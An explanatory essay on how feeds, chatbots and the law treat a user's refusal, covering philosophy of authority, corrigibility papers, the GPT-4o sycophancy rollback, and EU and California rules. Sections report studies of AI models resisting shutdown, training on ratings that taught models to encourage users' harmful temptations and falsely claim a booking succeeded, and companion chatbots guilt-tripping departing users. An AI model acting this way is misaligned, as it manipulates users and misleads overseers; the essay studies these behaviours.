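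As a remedy, they suggest that the robot start with a trial period in which it always obeys. For each order, it checks whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had been the first. With a suitable method of estimation, a robot with the right model should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. A platform could test its model in a similar way. If the model can't account for many of the refusals users make, the platform should consider that the model may be wrong before concluding that the users are.

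Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now. That is a good practical reason to honour refusals, since no platform has a complete model of its users. But if obedience is a precaution against bad models, the case for it weakens as models improve.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a different kind of deference in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). An ordinary reason counts for or against doing something, as a clip's humour counts in favour of showing it. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Ann receives an investment offer late in the evening and has until midnight to accept. She turns it down without assessing whether it is good or bad, because she is too tired to trust her judgment and has decided that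 her opinion of the offer that night shouldn't count.

Raz thought that legal rules work this way too. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, explains that for Raz a legal norm gives people a "protected" reason, which combines a reason to do what the norm prescribes with a reason not to act on the considerations against doing it. Raz also found exclusionary reasons throughout ordinary life, and Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, examines their role in moral duties. If a refusal gives a platform a protected reason, the platform should leave betting clips out and disregard how much the user would enjoy them. Ten views, or even a thousand, would then make no difference, because they are evidence about that enjoyment.

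Raz claimed that exclusionary reasons are widespread and, as Michael Moore notes in *Requiem for a Concept*, called this his book's only novel thesis. The claim has met a good deal of resistance. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that reasons which exclude others in a strong sense are extremely hard to find, and that in any weaker sense, excluding a reason looks the same as outweighing it.

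The difference between treating a refusal as evidence and treating it as an instruction seems real, at least in ranking software. Enough predicted engagement can outweigh a heavy penalty, as in the worked example for X, but it can't outweigh a hard filter, which removes an item whatever its score. Someone at the company has to choose whether a refusal triggers a penalty or a filter.

*Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* argues that weightier reasons, including reasons that an instruction excludes, can defeat the instruction even when it is legitimate. An exception to a refusal is easier to justify when it rests on a reason the refusal never covered. If a bookmaker collapsed with its customers' money, a platform could reasonably show a news clip about it to someone who had refused betting content as entertainment. It is much harder to imagine a clip enjoyable enough to justify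 ignoring the refusal on that ground alone.

On Raz's general account, an authority is legitimate when people act better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. By that standard, a platform should obey users' refusals if doing so serves them better than overriding the ones it considers mistaken. This may well be true even of a platform with a good model, since it profits from viewing and can be overconfident about which refusals are mistakes. But this justification still depends on accuracy, so it would not require a sufficiently reliable system to obey.

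### Does a no to a feed work like other refusals?

Under the ethics of consent, other people must respect a refusal whether or not it accurately reflects what the person prefers. A competent adult can turn down a medical examination or a visitor for a bad reason, or for none, and others still have to comply. The refusal stands until the person does something that both sides understand as lifting it. A homeowner who tells a neighbour to stay out of the garden, then chats pleasantly when the neighbour appears there, has not given permission to enter. Someone who says no to a sexual advance and then stops resisting has not said yes. Similarly, a user who has refused a type of clip doesn't lift that refusal by watching one, even if they enjoy it.

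But a feed is not much like a body or a garden. It is partly the platform's own publication, and a clip that appears there doesn't touch or trespass on anyone. A doctor can comply with a refusal by doing nothing, whereas a feed has to show something. The viewer also engages with the clip, much like a dinner guest who turned down cake and is now eating it. Few people would say that the host wrongs this guest by offering a second slice. However, the platform is like a host who kept bringing the cake back after the guest had asked for none.

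These differences make ignoring a refusal in a feed much less serious than ignoring one about a person's body. They also suggest that the user's authority is better based on the platform's offer. The platform put a button on the screen and told people what it was for, and the user chose to press it. That is closer to a promise than to a right over one's body, but like that right, a promise rules out some reasons for breaking it. Someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret can't justify revealing it by saying that the friend would probably enjoy the attention.

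A refusal of this kind binds the platform only to what it offered. A platform that offers "Don't recommend channel" promises something definite, so the Mozilla volunteers who saw rejected channels return had a clear complaint. It promises much less with "Not interested", and a user who pressed that on one clip can't fairly claim that the platform agreed to remove a whole subject. Where people have a legal right to refuse, the platform must honor the refusal whatever it offered.

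Consent can also be too easy to obtain. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline while a prompt to install an update keeps appearing on the screen. They eventually click "Agree" without reading the terms. The click is explicit, but the pressure makes it weak evidence that they accept the terms. If a feed keeps showing refused clips until the user watches one, watching it is even weaker evidence of consent, because the user was under similar pressure and never explicitly agreed.

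A platform that overrules the betting user's refusal for the user's own good doesn't meet the conditions that Scanlon's lectures set out for laws of that kind. Laws that restrict people's choices for their own good are likely to seem justified when the choice risks a very serious loss and the circumstances make people poor at avoiding it. The choice must also matter little to them as self-expression, and the mistake must be common enough that the law doesn't mark any one group as inferior. Overruling the betting user fails the first condition, because someone who wrongly refuses betting clips loses only a little entertainment. Even if the platform is 95% confident, it has no good reason not to ask the user.

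### Which self has the authority?

A user might press a button on Sunday to refuse some content, then watch it on Tuesday. The user has as much right to decide on Tuesday as on Sunday, so treating the refusal as an instruction still requires a reason why the earlier choice should override the later one.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered one answer in a 1971 essay, based on a kind of meta-preference, a desire about which of one's desires should move one to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire, as MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire they act on. In a passage quoted in Pomona College teaching notes, the unwilling addict can say that "a force other than [their] own" drives them to the drug.

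If the betting user is like the unwilling addict, Sunday's refusal expresses what they want to want, and they watched on Tuesday against their will. But pressing a button doesn't prove this, since the user may have found the clip dull. Frankfurt's view also faces the objection that Bernheim and Rangel raised about choices. A desire about desires is still a desire, so we need a further reason to give it authority over the others.

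In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) asks which side other people should take when a person's preferences conflict. He begins with a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, despite his pleas, while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Few people would blame them. Schelling distinguishes such conflicts from ordinary changes of mood. When he plans a ski holiday months ahead, he wants his later preferences to govern it. But he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knows he would otherwise stay up for the late film. Someone with a gambling problem who refuses betting clips is likewise asking for a temptation to be removed.

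Schelling also gives reasons to take the present self seriously. He points out that he writes about alarm clocks only when he is awake, so his writing leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed. It is easy to be brave about having a leg cauterised when it isn't about to happen. It is also easy on Sunday to give up Tuesday's entertainment, but the Tuesday self has to sit through the duller evening and may know more by then, for example that a worry about money has passed.

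Schelling describes American law as usually favoring the present self. A person can't check into a weight-loss farm and legally bind its managers to refuse a later request to leave. He favors exploring legal ways for people to bind themselves, but worries that the wrong self might act first, that circumstances might change, and that employers or judges might pressure people into "voluntary" restrictions. He doubts that there is always one authentic self, and if both selves are authentic, the problem is how to treat them fairly.

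Typically, one self plans ahead to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Schelling mentions the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that this difference could help identify the authentic self. Sunday's user fits the description of the planner, but Tuesday's user had no need to plan, because the feed was already showing the clips.

Ulysses is the usual model for binding a future self. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which he learns how to pass the Sirens. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A user who presses "Not interested" asks for fewer clips, but doesn't ask the platform to ignore a later change of mind. An ordinary refusal therefore leaves the user free to withdraw it later, but just watching a clip doesn't withdraw it.

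### Building obedience in

Several later papers try to make machines defer without relying on doubt about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result works only for a machine that already tries to serve the person, and building one is an unsolved problem. A feed that ranks by engagement doesn't meet that condition. Meeting it may not be enough either. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later work on *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that private information can lead even a well-aligned machine to resist shutdown.

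Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes an agent deferential by giving it a small set of separate goals in strict order of priority. A lower goal matters only when the higher ones are tied, so no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring the off switch. A feed that removes refused clips first and then ranks the rest by weighted score gives refusals the same kind of priority.

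*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every act and requires preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. For the betting user, the platform would similarly keep separate records of what the user enjoys and what the user has refused. It could then predict that the user would love betting clips and still leave them out.

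In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether satisfying preferences should be the goal. Preferences change with time and setting, so a system that serves someone for years has no single set to satisfy. If it serves only the current ones, it may shape them. If it combines the person's past, present and future preferences, it has to decide how much weight to give each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use preferences as data and hold the system to the standards of a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what the person wants and doesn't try to optimise their life.

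For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant also respects a person's values, which can take priority over immediate requests. That standard would support the refusal of someone trying to stop gambling. But a system could also use it to dismiss a refusal as a passing mood, so it matters a good deal who sets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to set it collectively.

They also point out that a system that compares its prospects under different instructions has an incentive to get the user to give whichever one brings it more reward. A feed that predicts more viewing without a refusal, for example, would benefit from persuading the user to lift it. Drawing on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, they suggest a system that compares outcomes only when they follow the same sequence of instructions. It could still look for the best feed without betting clips, but would have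 no preference between that feed and one with them. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

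## How do chatbots treat a user's no?

A user can tell a chatbot in plain words to drop a subject, which gives the system far more information than pressing "Not interested". Suppose the betting user asks a chatbot to stop bringing up gambling, then writes three long paragraphs the next time it mentions the weekend's odds. The model processes the request as part of the conversation before each reply, so the request can change its replies immediately. The company may also train later models on the conversation, in which the request and the three paragraphs are conflicting evidence of what users like.

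### How a reaction becomes training data

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company refines a model after its initial training on text. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals often come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights, much as X's staff choose the weights for its feed.

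Users' reactions can feed into this process in several forms, and a refusal can get lost in each of them:

| Reaction | How a company can use it | How a refusal gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | As a score for the whole answer | A wrong fact and an unwanted subject get the same thumbs-down |
| Edited or reworded request | As a sign that the first answer failed | The new request may not mention what was wrong |
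| Complaint in the chat | As guidance for writing a better answer | Developers may filter it out because it applies to only one person |
| Length of use | As a reward for keeping people talking | An argument about the refusal counts as more use |

Length of use can matter even if no reward signal includes it. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use it. A model that keeps people talking could do well in this test.

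### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that gave users' ratings more influence over its behaviour. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its replies were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

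The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this signal, together with other changes such as better use of memory, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users' reactions also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, although none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

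Here the explicit signal was the misleading one, so a company can't assume that deliberate feedback is always more trustworthy than behaviour. People rate an answer moments after reading it, when flattery is pleasant and any bad advice hasn't yet caused harm. A thumbs-down can mislead too, for example when someone presses it because they dislike an accurate criticism of their business plan.

The effect of an objection also depends on how the company uses it. A chatbot can follow "stop criticising my plan" as an instruction from one user. But if the company uses the same message in training as evidence that criticism makes answers worse, the chatbot becomes more flattering to all users.

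### Training on simulated approval

About six months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how strongly such training could affect a model's behavior. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Their method needs only individual answers labeled good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because users rarely rate two answers to the same prompt. After each round of ratings, they retrained the model and collected more.

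In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated it higher if it encouraged them, so within a few rounds the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement, it still learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and it behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who says they are trying to stop gambling, but would be pleased to hear that one more bet is fine, could be at risk in the same way.

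The researchers only partly succeeded in preventing this. In another scenario, a ticket-booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy scenario, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

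The simulated users were language models that the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this would happen with real users. The models were also small and are now old. Still, the GPT-4o update later showed a milder version of the same tendency with real users.

### Learning from what a complaint says

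Users who complain usually explain what was wrong, so developers should be able to learn more from a complaint than from a thumbs-down. Complaints are also common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined 109 real conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, little of it positive. In one of their two collections, many of the users who praised an answer had been trying to get the model to break its safety rules.

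Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model rewrite the answers that people had complained about, taking the complaints into account. Training on these rewrites improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from a complaint without writing a new answer. In its example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they said YES or NO only. The method compares how likely the model is to write each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in front of it:

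signal = log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the model had a 60% chance of adding more words after "YES", and the complaint would have cut this to 5%. The signal is log 0.05 − log 0.6, or about −2.5, so training discourages the extra words. The complaint hardly changes the probability of "YES", so training has little effect on that word.

People don't type every objection. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) takes answers that disappointed users and compares rewrites based on the user's next message with rewrites based on what the user was privately thinking.

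Developers often use another language model to judge whether a revised answer is better, but without the user's complaint in its input, that model may score the answer that ignored the complaint higher. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested this by having a reward model compare answers with and without the complaint. It scored the rewritten answer above the original 89% of the time with the complaint and 61% without it. They also compared the rewrite with a fresh answer that the same strong model had written without the complaint. The rewrite won 48% of these comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't.

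Judges can also miss plain factual corrections. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and had models revise the answers with or without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

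They then looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the one without had not. A stronger model acting as judge should have preferred the corrected answer every time:

| Model that revised the answer | Judge preferred the corrected answer: planted errors | Judge preferred the corrected answer: real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

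The figures for real complaints are less certain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check of whether a revision resolved the complaint.

Personal objections may not reach a judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which were 47.9% of those they found. This leaves out, for example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The exclusion makes sense, since one vegan's request shouldn't change everyone's recipes. "Stop bringing up gambling" is also a personal request that doesn't belong in shared training, so the chatbot has to keep it in the conversation or in a stored memory of that user.

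*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) summarises each user's past conversations as a persona to include personal preferences in training. This could help people whose wishes are consistent. However, if someone chats about betting for months and then asks once to stop, the summary could easily describe a betting fan. The method also discards any rewrite that scores below the original answer, even though it follows what the user asked for. This protects the model from harmful requests, but it could also discard a rewrite that respects a harmless refusal if the scoring model scores it too low.

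### When a user says goodbye

A user who says goodbye is refusing further conversation, and some companion apps respond by pressuring the user to stay. These apps, which include Replika and Character.ai, offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. Most earn money from adverts, subscriptions or purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

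They then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints of something interesting to come, and role-play in which the chatbot physically stopped the user from leaving.

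The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended these replies or whether their models learned them from dramatic dialogue in their training data.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

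| Reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea not to leave, because the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
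| A promise of "one more thing" before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly longer than the polite goodbye did. Anger led people to send more messages after all five, and curiosity explained part of the effect of promising one more thing. Enjoyment explained none of the increase.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the person clearly repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot. A system that counted messages would record all these replies as engagement, although much of it consisted of people refusing again.

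The researchers paid the participants and told them when to say goodbye, so people who decide for themselves to leave may react differently. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on how long someone has been talking to the chatbot. In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked about as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

Companies might not hear from dissatisfied users about the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing. In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating out of 100 was 74 after the arm-grabbing, 70 after the plea not to leave, and 46 after a neutral reply. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, not significantly different from the neutral reply, although people recognised the promise as more manipulative.

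### OpenAI's rules on stopping and engagement

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. A user's instructions override the model's ordinary defaults, but instructions from OpenAI, or from a developer who has built an app on the model, override the user's. A companion app's developer could therefore set rules that conflict with a user's wishes. However, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, which should rule out an instruction to make departing users feel guilty.

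When two of a user's instructions conflict, the chatbot should follow the later one. If it isn't clear whether the user has changed the subject, the chatbot should lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies, taking into account how much time has passed. A user who refused the topic of betting and later asks for Saturday's odds has therefore set aside that refusal, at least for that question. If the chatbot raises betting and the user merely answers at length, the user has given no new instruction, so the refusal should stand. The chatbot's own messages have no authority under these rules, so it can't override a refusal by bringing the subject up again.

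In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits can reflect compulsion as well as lasting value.

OpenAI's later post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial, although a user who has said goodbye has already made that judgment. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that its models don't yet fully follow the rules, partly because training can teach them unintended behaviour.

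OpenAI has been slower to act on people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In its account of the GPT-4o update, it said its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its process for approving releases. By December 2025, it had added reminders to take a break during long sessions. These may help people who have lost track of time, but they don't determine how the chatbot replies to someone who has already decided to leave.

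### Keeping to "don't do that" in a long chat

Whether a refusal lasts also depends on how reliably models follow earlier instructions, and tests from 2026 disagree about whether they get worse as a conversation goes on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations in *SEQUOR*, using constraints taken from real ones. Even with a single constraint, models' accuracy fell as the conversation grew, in some cases by more than 11%. With several constraints at once, it fell by more than 40%.

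*ComplexIF* (2026) found no such decline in conversations of 4 to 10 user messages. It estimated a gain of 0.53 percentage points per extra message (standard error 0.46). The 95% range runs from a loss of about 0.4 points per message to a gain of about 1.4, so a fall of more than two or three points from 4 to 10 messages is unlikely. It also found no consistent decline as more messages followed the user's statement of a constraint. These findings are compatible with the earlier result if the decline mostly starts in longer conversations.

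The usual explanation for a decline is that the model loses track of what the user said. This can happen in ChatGPT when a conversation grows too long for the model to process. The system then drops part of it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts are missing. A refusal from the first few minutes could be among them.

But a model can also break a rule it can repeat. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with firm constraints and a list of "banned moves", then pressured them to keep revising their ideas. It tested separately whether the models could restate the brief and whether they obeyed it. Its main finding, that models broke constraints they could still restate, casts doubt on forgetting as the cause of the decline. Having the models restate the brief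 along the way helped only some of them. The banned moves are the closest any of these tests comes to "don't do that", though they concern research proposals, not subjects that a person finds distressing.

### Remembering a refusal

A chatbot needs a memory to carry a refusal into later conversations, usually a list of short statements about the user. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), agents with memory got better at following people's preferences over repeated sessions, and the people working with them became more satisfied.

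The system first has to save the refusal. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, sets rules for what to save. The user must have stated or confirmed the information, and it must be about the right person, likely to change later answers, and hard to find out again. By default, the rules exclude one-off complaints and passing emotions. "Never bring up gambling with me again" should qualify, but "ugh, enough about gambling" might not, even if the user meant the same thing by both. A single press of "Not interested" is similarly ambiguous, but a chatbot can easily ask what the user meant.

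A saved refusal may affect conversations that have nothing to do with it. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that many systems add everything they have stored about a user to every new conversation, and it tests whether memories intrude on unrelated subjects or make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. If the refusal is included in every conversation, a chatbot helping with probability homework might avoid every example involving dice, or might say that it is avoiding gambling and so remind the user of the subject they wanted to forget.

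*PairPref* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to apply a preference the user still holds and when to set it aside. For example, someone who has asked a chatbot not to mention gambling would probably still want to know that the "investment app" they are asking about is a betting site.

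## Where does the law make a refusal binding?

Companies mostly decide how much weight to give a refusal, but legislators and judges have set rules for a few kinds. In Europe and California, a company must obey some refusals whatever its preference model predicts, and may override others if it has a good enough reason.

### Two rules in one article

Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains both kinds of rule. It lets people object to an organisation's use of their personal data, and the effect of an objection depends on why the organisation uses the data.

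An organisation that uses someone's personal data for direct marketing must stop if that person objects. They don't have to give a reason, and the organisation can't refuse because they always click on the adverts. The rule also covers profiling for marketing. A bookmaker that uses browsing data to target likely gamblers must therefore exclude anyone who objects, even someone who placed a bet through last week's marketing email.

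For other uses, a person can object when the organisation's legal basis is a public task or its own "legitimate interests". They have to give grounds relating to their own situation, such as trying to stop gambling. The organisation must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A bank that uses transaction records to detect fraud could probably demonstrate such grounds, but a platform that wants to keep recommending betting clips would probably need more than evidence that the person watches them.

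Even the weaker rule favours the refusal, because the organisation has the burden of proof. Under Article 18, the person can also make the organisation restrict its use of the data until the dispute is settled. A system that uses a weighted score can still recommend the clips during that time.

Both rules could apply to a betting feed, the first to a bookmaker's targeted advert and the second to a tipster's unpaid clip. The boundary between them is disputed. In a British case about the same wording, the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll argued that Facebook's targeted adverts were direct marketing, and Meta disagreed. No court decided the point, because they settled in March 2025, when Meta agreed to stop using her data to target adverts at her.

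Article 21 also lets people refuse a use of their data, but not a topic. Joanna, who switched off Facebook's health-related labels, might have done better to object to the profiling itself, which would also have covered the labels Facebook inferred later. But she could still have seen an advert about cancer that Facebook showed to everyone.

### What the Digital Services Act leaves open

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with feeds more directly. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. People often call such designs dark patterns. The article lets the European Commission issue guidelines on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made.

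Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. If a feed has several versions, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the feed appears. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer more than one version, but Article 38 requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system. The usual example is a chronological feed of followed accounts.

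None of these articles mentions "Not interested" buttons or specifies how much a press must count. Article 27 arguably requires a platform to describe the button, since pressing it influences the ranking, but the platform could accurately say that the effect is small. The betting user could use Article 38 to escape personalised betting clips, but would lose personalised cooking videos too and would still see posts from any tipster they follow.

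Article 25 is more promising. If a channel keeps appearing after a user presses "Don't recommend channel", the label could well be deceptive. It would be harder to show that "Not interested" is deceptive, because it implies so little about what will happen. Article 25 also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law on unfair practices already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), so a complaint about a misleading button might have to rely on consumer law instead.

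The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit signals over their behaviour. The guidelines aren't binding, and there is no equivalent for adults.

### A choice of feed that didn't last

Facebook and Instagram had versions of their main feeds without profiling, but Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, objected that the apps always opened on Meta's own feed, even for people who had previously picked another. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, recounts that the organisation first complained to the Irish regulator with other groups in April 2025. When talks with Meta failed, it asked the Amsterdam District Court for a fast-track order before the Dutch election of 29 October.

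On 2 October, the court found that Meta had broken the DSA. The court's main reason, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), was that people who select the chronological feed have generally thought about that choice, whereas people who then move to another part of the app are just using it normally. Moving around the app therefore couldn't count as a decision to return to the profiled feed. The court thought it plausible that having to choose again every time would wear people down, and it called the design a dark pattern.

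The court also checked whether users could find the alternative feed on each screen. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* lists the results:

| Screen | Did it comply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home page on iPhone and web | Yes | Users could switch directly |
| Instagram home page on Android, and Reels on all versions | No | The switch was behind a logo or label, or appeared only after swiping |
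| Facebook home page | No | Users had to go through two menus |
| Facebook comments | Yes | Users could change "Most relevant" to "Latest" |
| Facebook Reels | No | There was no feed without profiling, and a search page was no substitute |

The court gave Meta two weeks to fix the screens that failed and to preserve each user's choice when they moved around the app or reopened it. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. The court refused to make Meta label its feeds as "Profiled". It also didn't decide whether Meta could remove functions from the chronological version, such as direct access to messages, because Bits of Freedom hadn't asked for an order on that.

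The betting user could cite this judgment because the court held that later behaviour didn't undo a deliberate choice. But opening Reels is almost no evidence of which kind of feed a person wants, while finishing ten betting clips is at least weak evidence of whether they want betting clips. The court also presumed that people think before they change feeds, and that presumption is weaker for a button someone can press in a second.

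### The appeal

Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, takes the two arguments together as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. That may be too harsh, since lawyers often make fallback arguments that are inconsistent with each other, but Meta's estimate was certainly too long.

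By late October, Meta was telling the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) that it could finish the changes by the end of January. It said they affected the core of its systems and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. The judges accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks. They suspended enforcement until 31 December, so nobody could enforce the order on election day, although they noted that it also applied after the election. Meta made the changes for most users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original judgment. The remaining 4% or so had to wait until at least mid-March.

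On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court also rejected its argument about design, because the judges thought users would understand that a small downward arrow opens a menu.

The appeal judgment adds less support for persistent choices than the result suggests. Before the hearing, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest the finding in full proceedings. The appeal was therefore mainly about urgency and penalties, and the reasoning on persistence still comes from one judge in a fast-track case. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that a win there could let it restore the old design.

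In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") reported that Meta now seemed to be following every part of the order. Finding this out had taken months of testing. Meta introduced the changes in stages, and it often shows different groups of users different versions of the same screen to see which works best. When testers found a screen that didn't comply, they couldn't tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach.

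### Refusing once for every website

A Dutch Facebook user still has to make the choice on each platform. In California, a person can refuse once in their browser, and the refusal applies on the site of every business the law covers.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for adverts based on their activity on other companies' sites and apps. They can opt out through a link on each website, or turn on a signal such as the Global Privacy Control, which the browser sends automatically with each page request. A business must treat the signal as a valid opt-out for that browser and, if it knows who the person is, for the person.

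The state's regulations also cover a signal that conflicts with another choice the person has made. If someone once allowed a shop to share their data and now visits its website with the signal on, the shop must obey the signal, but it may point out the conflict and ask whether the person agrees to the sharing. Continuing to shop doesn't count as an answer. Under the Act, hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of content isn't consent. In general, a business must wait at least 12 months after an opt-out before asking the person to reconsider.

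An investigator can check compliance by turning the signal on, loading a page and recording where the data goes. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. Since January 2026, businesses have had to show visitors whether they have processed the signal, and from January 2027 browsers must include a setting that sends it.

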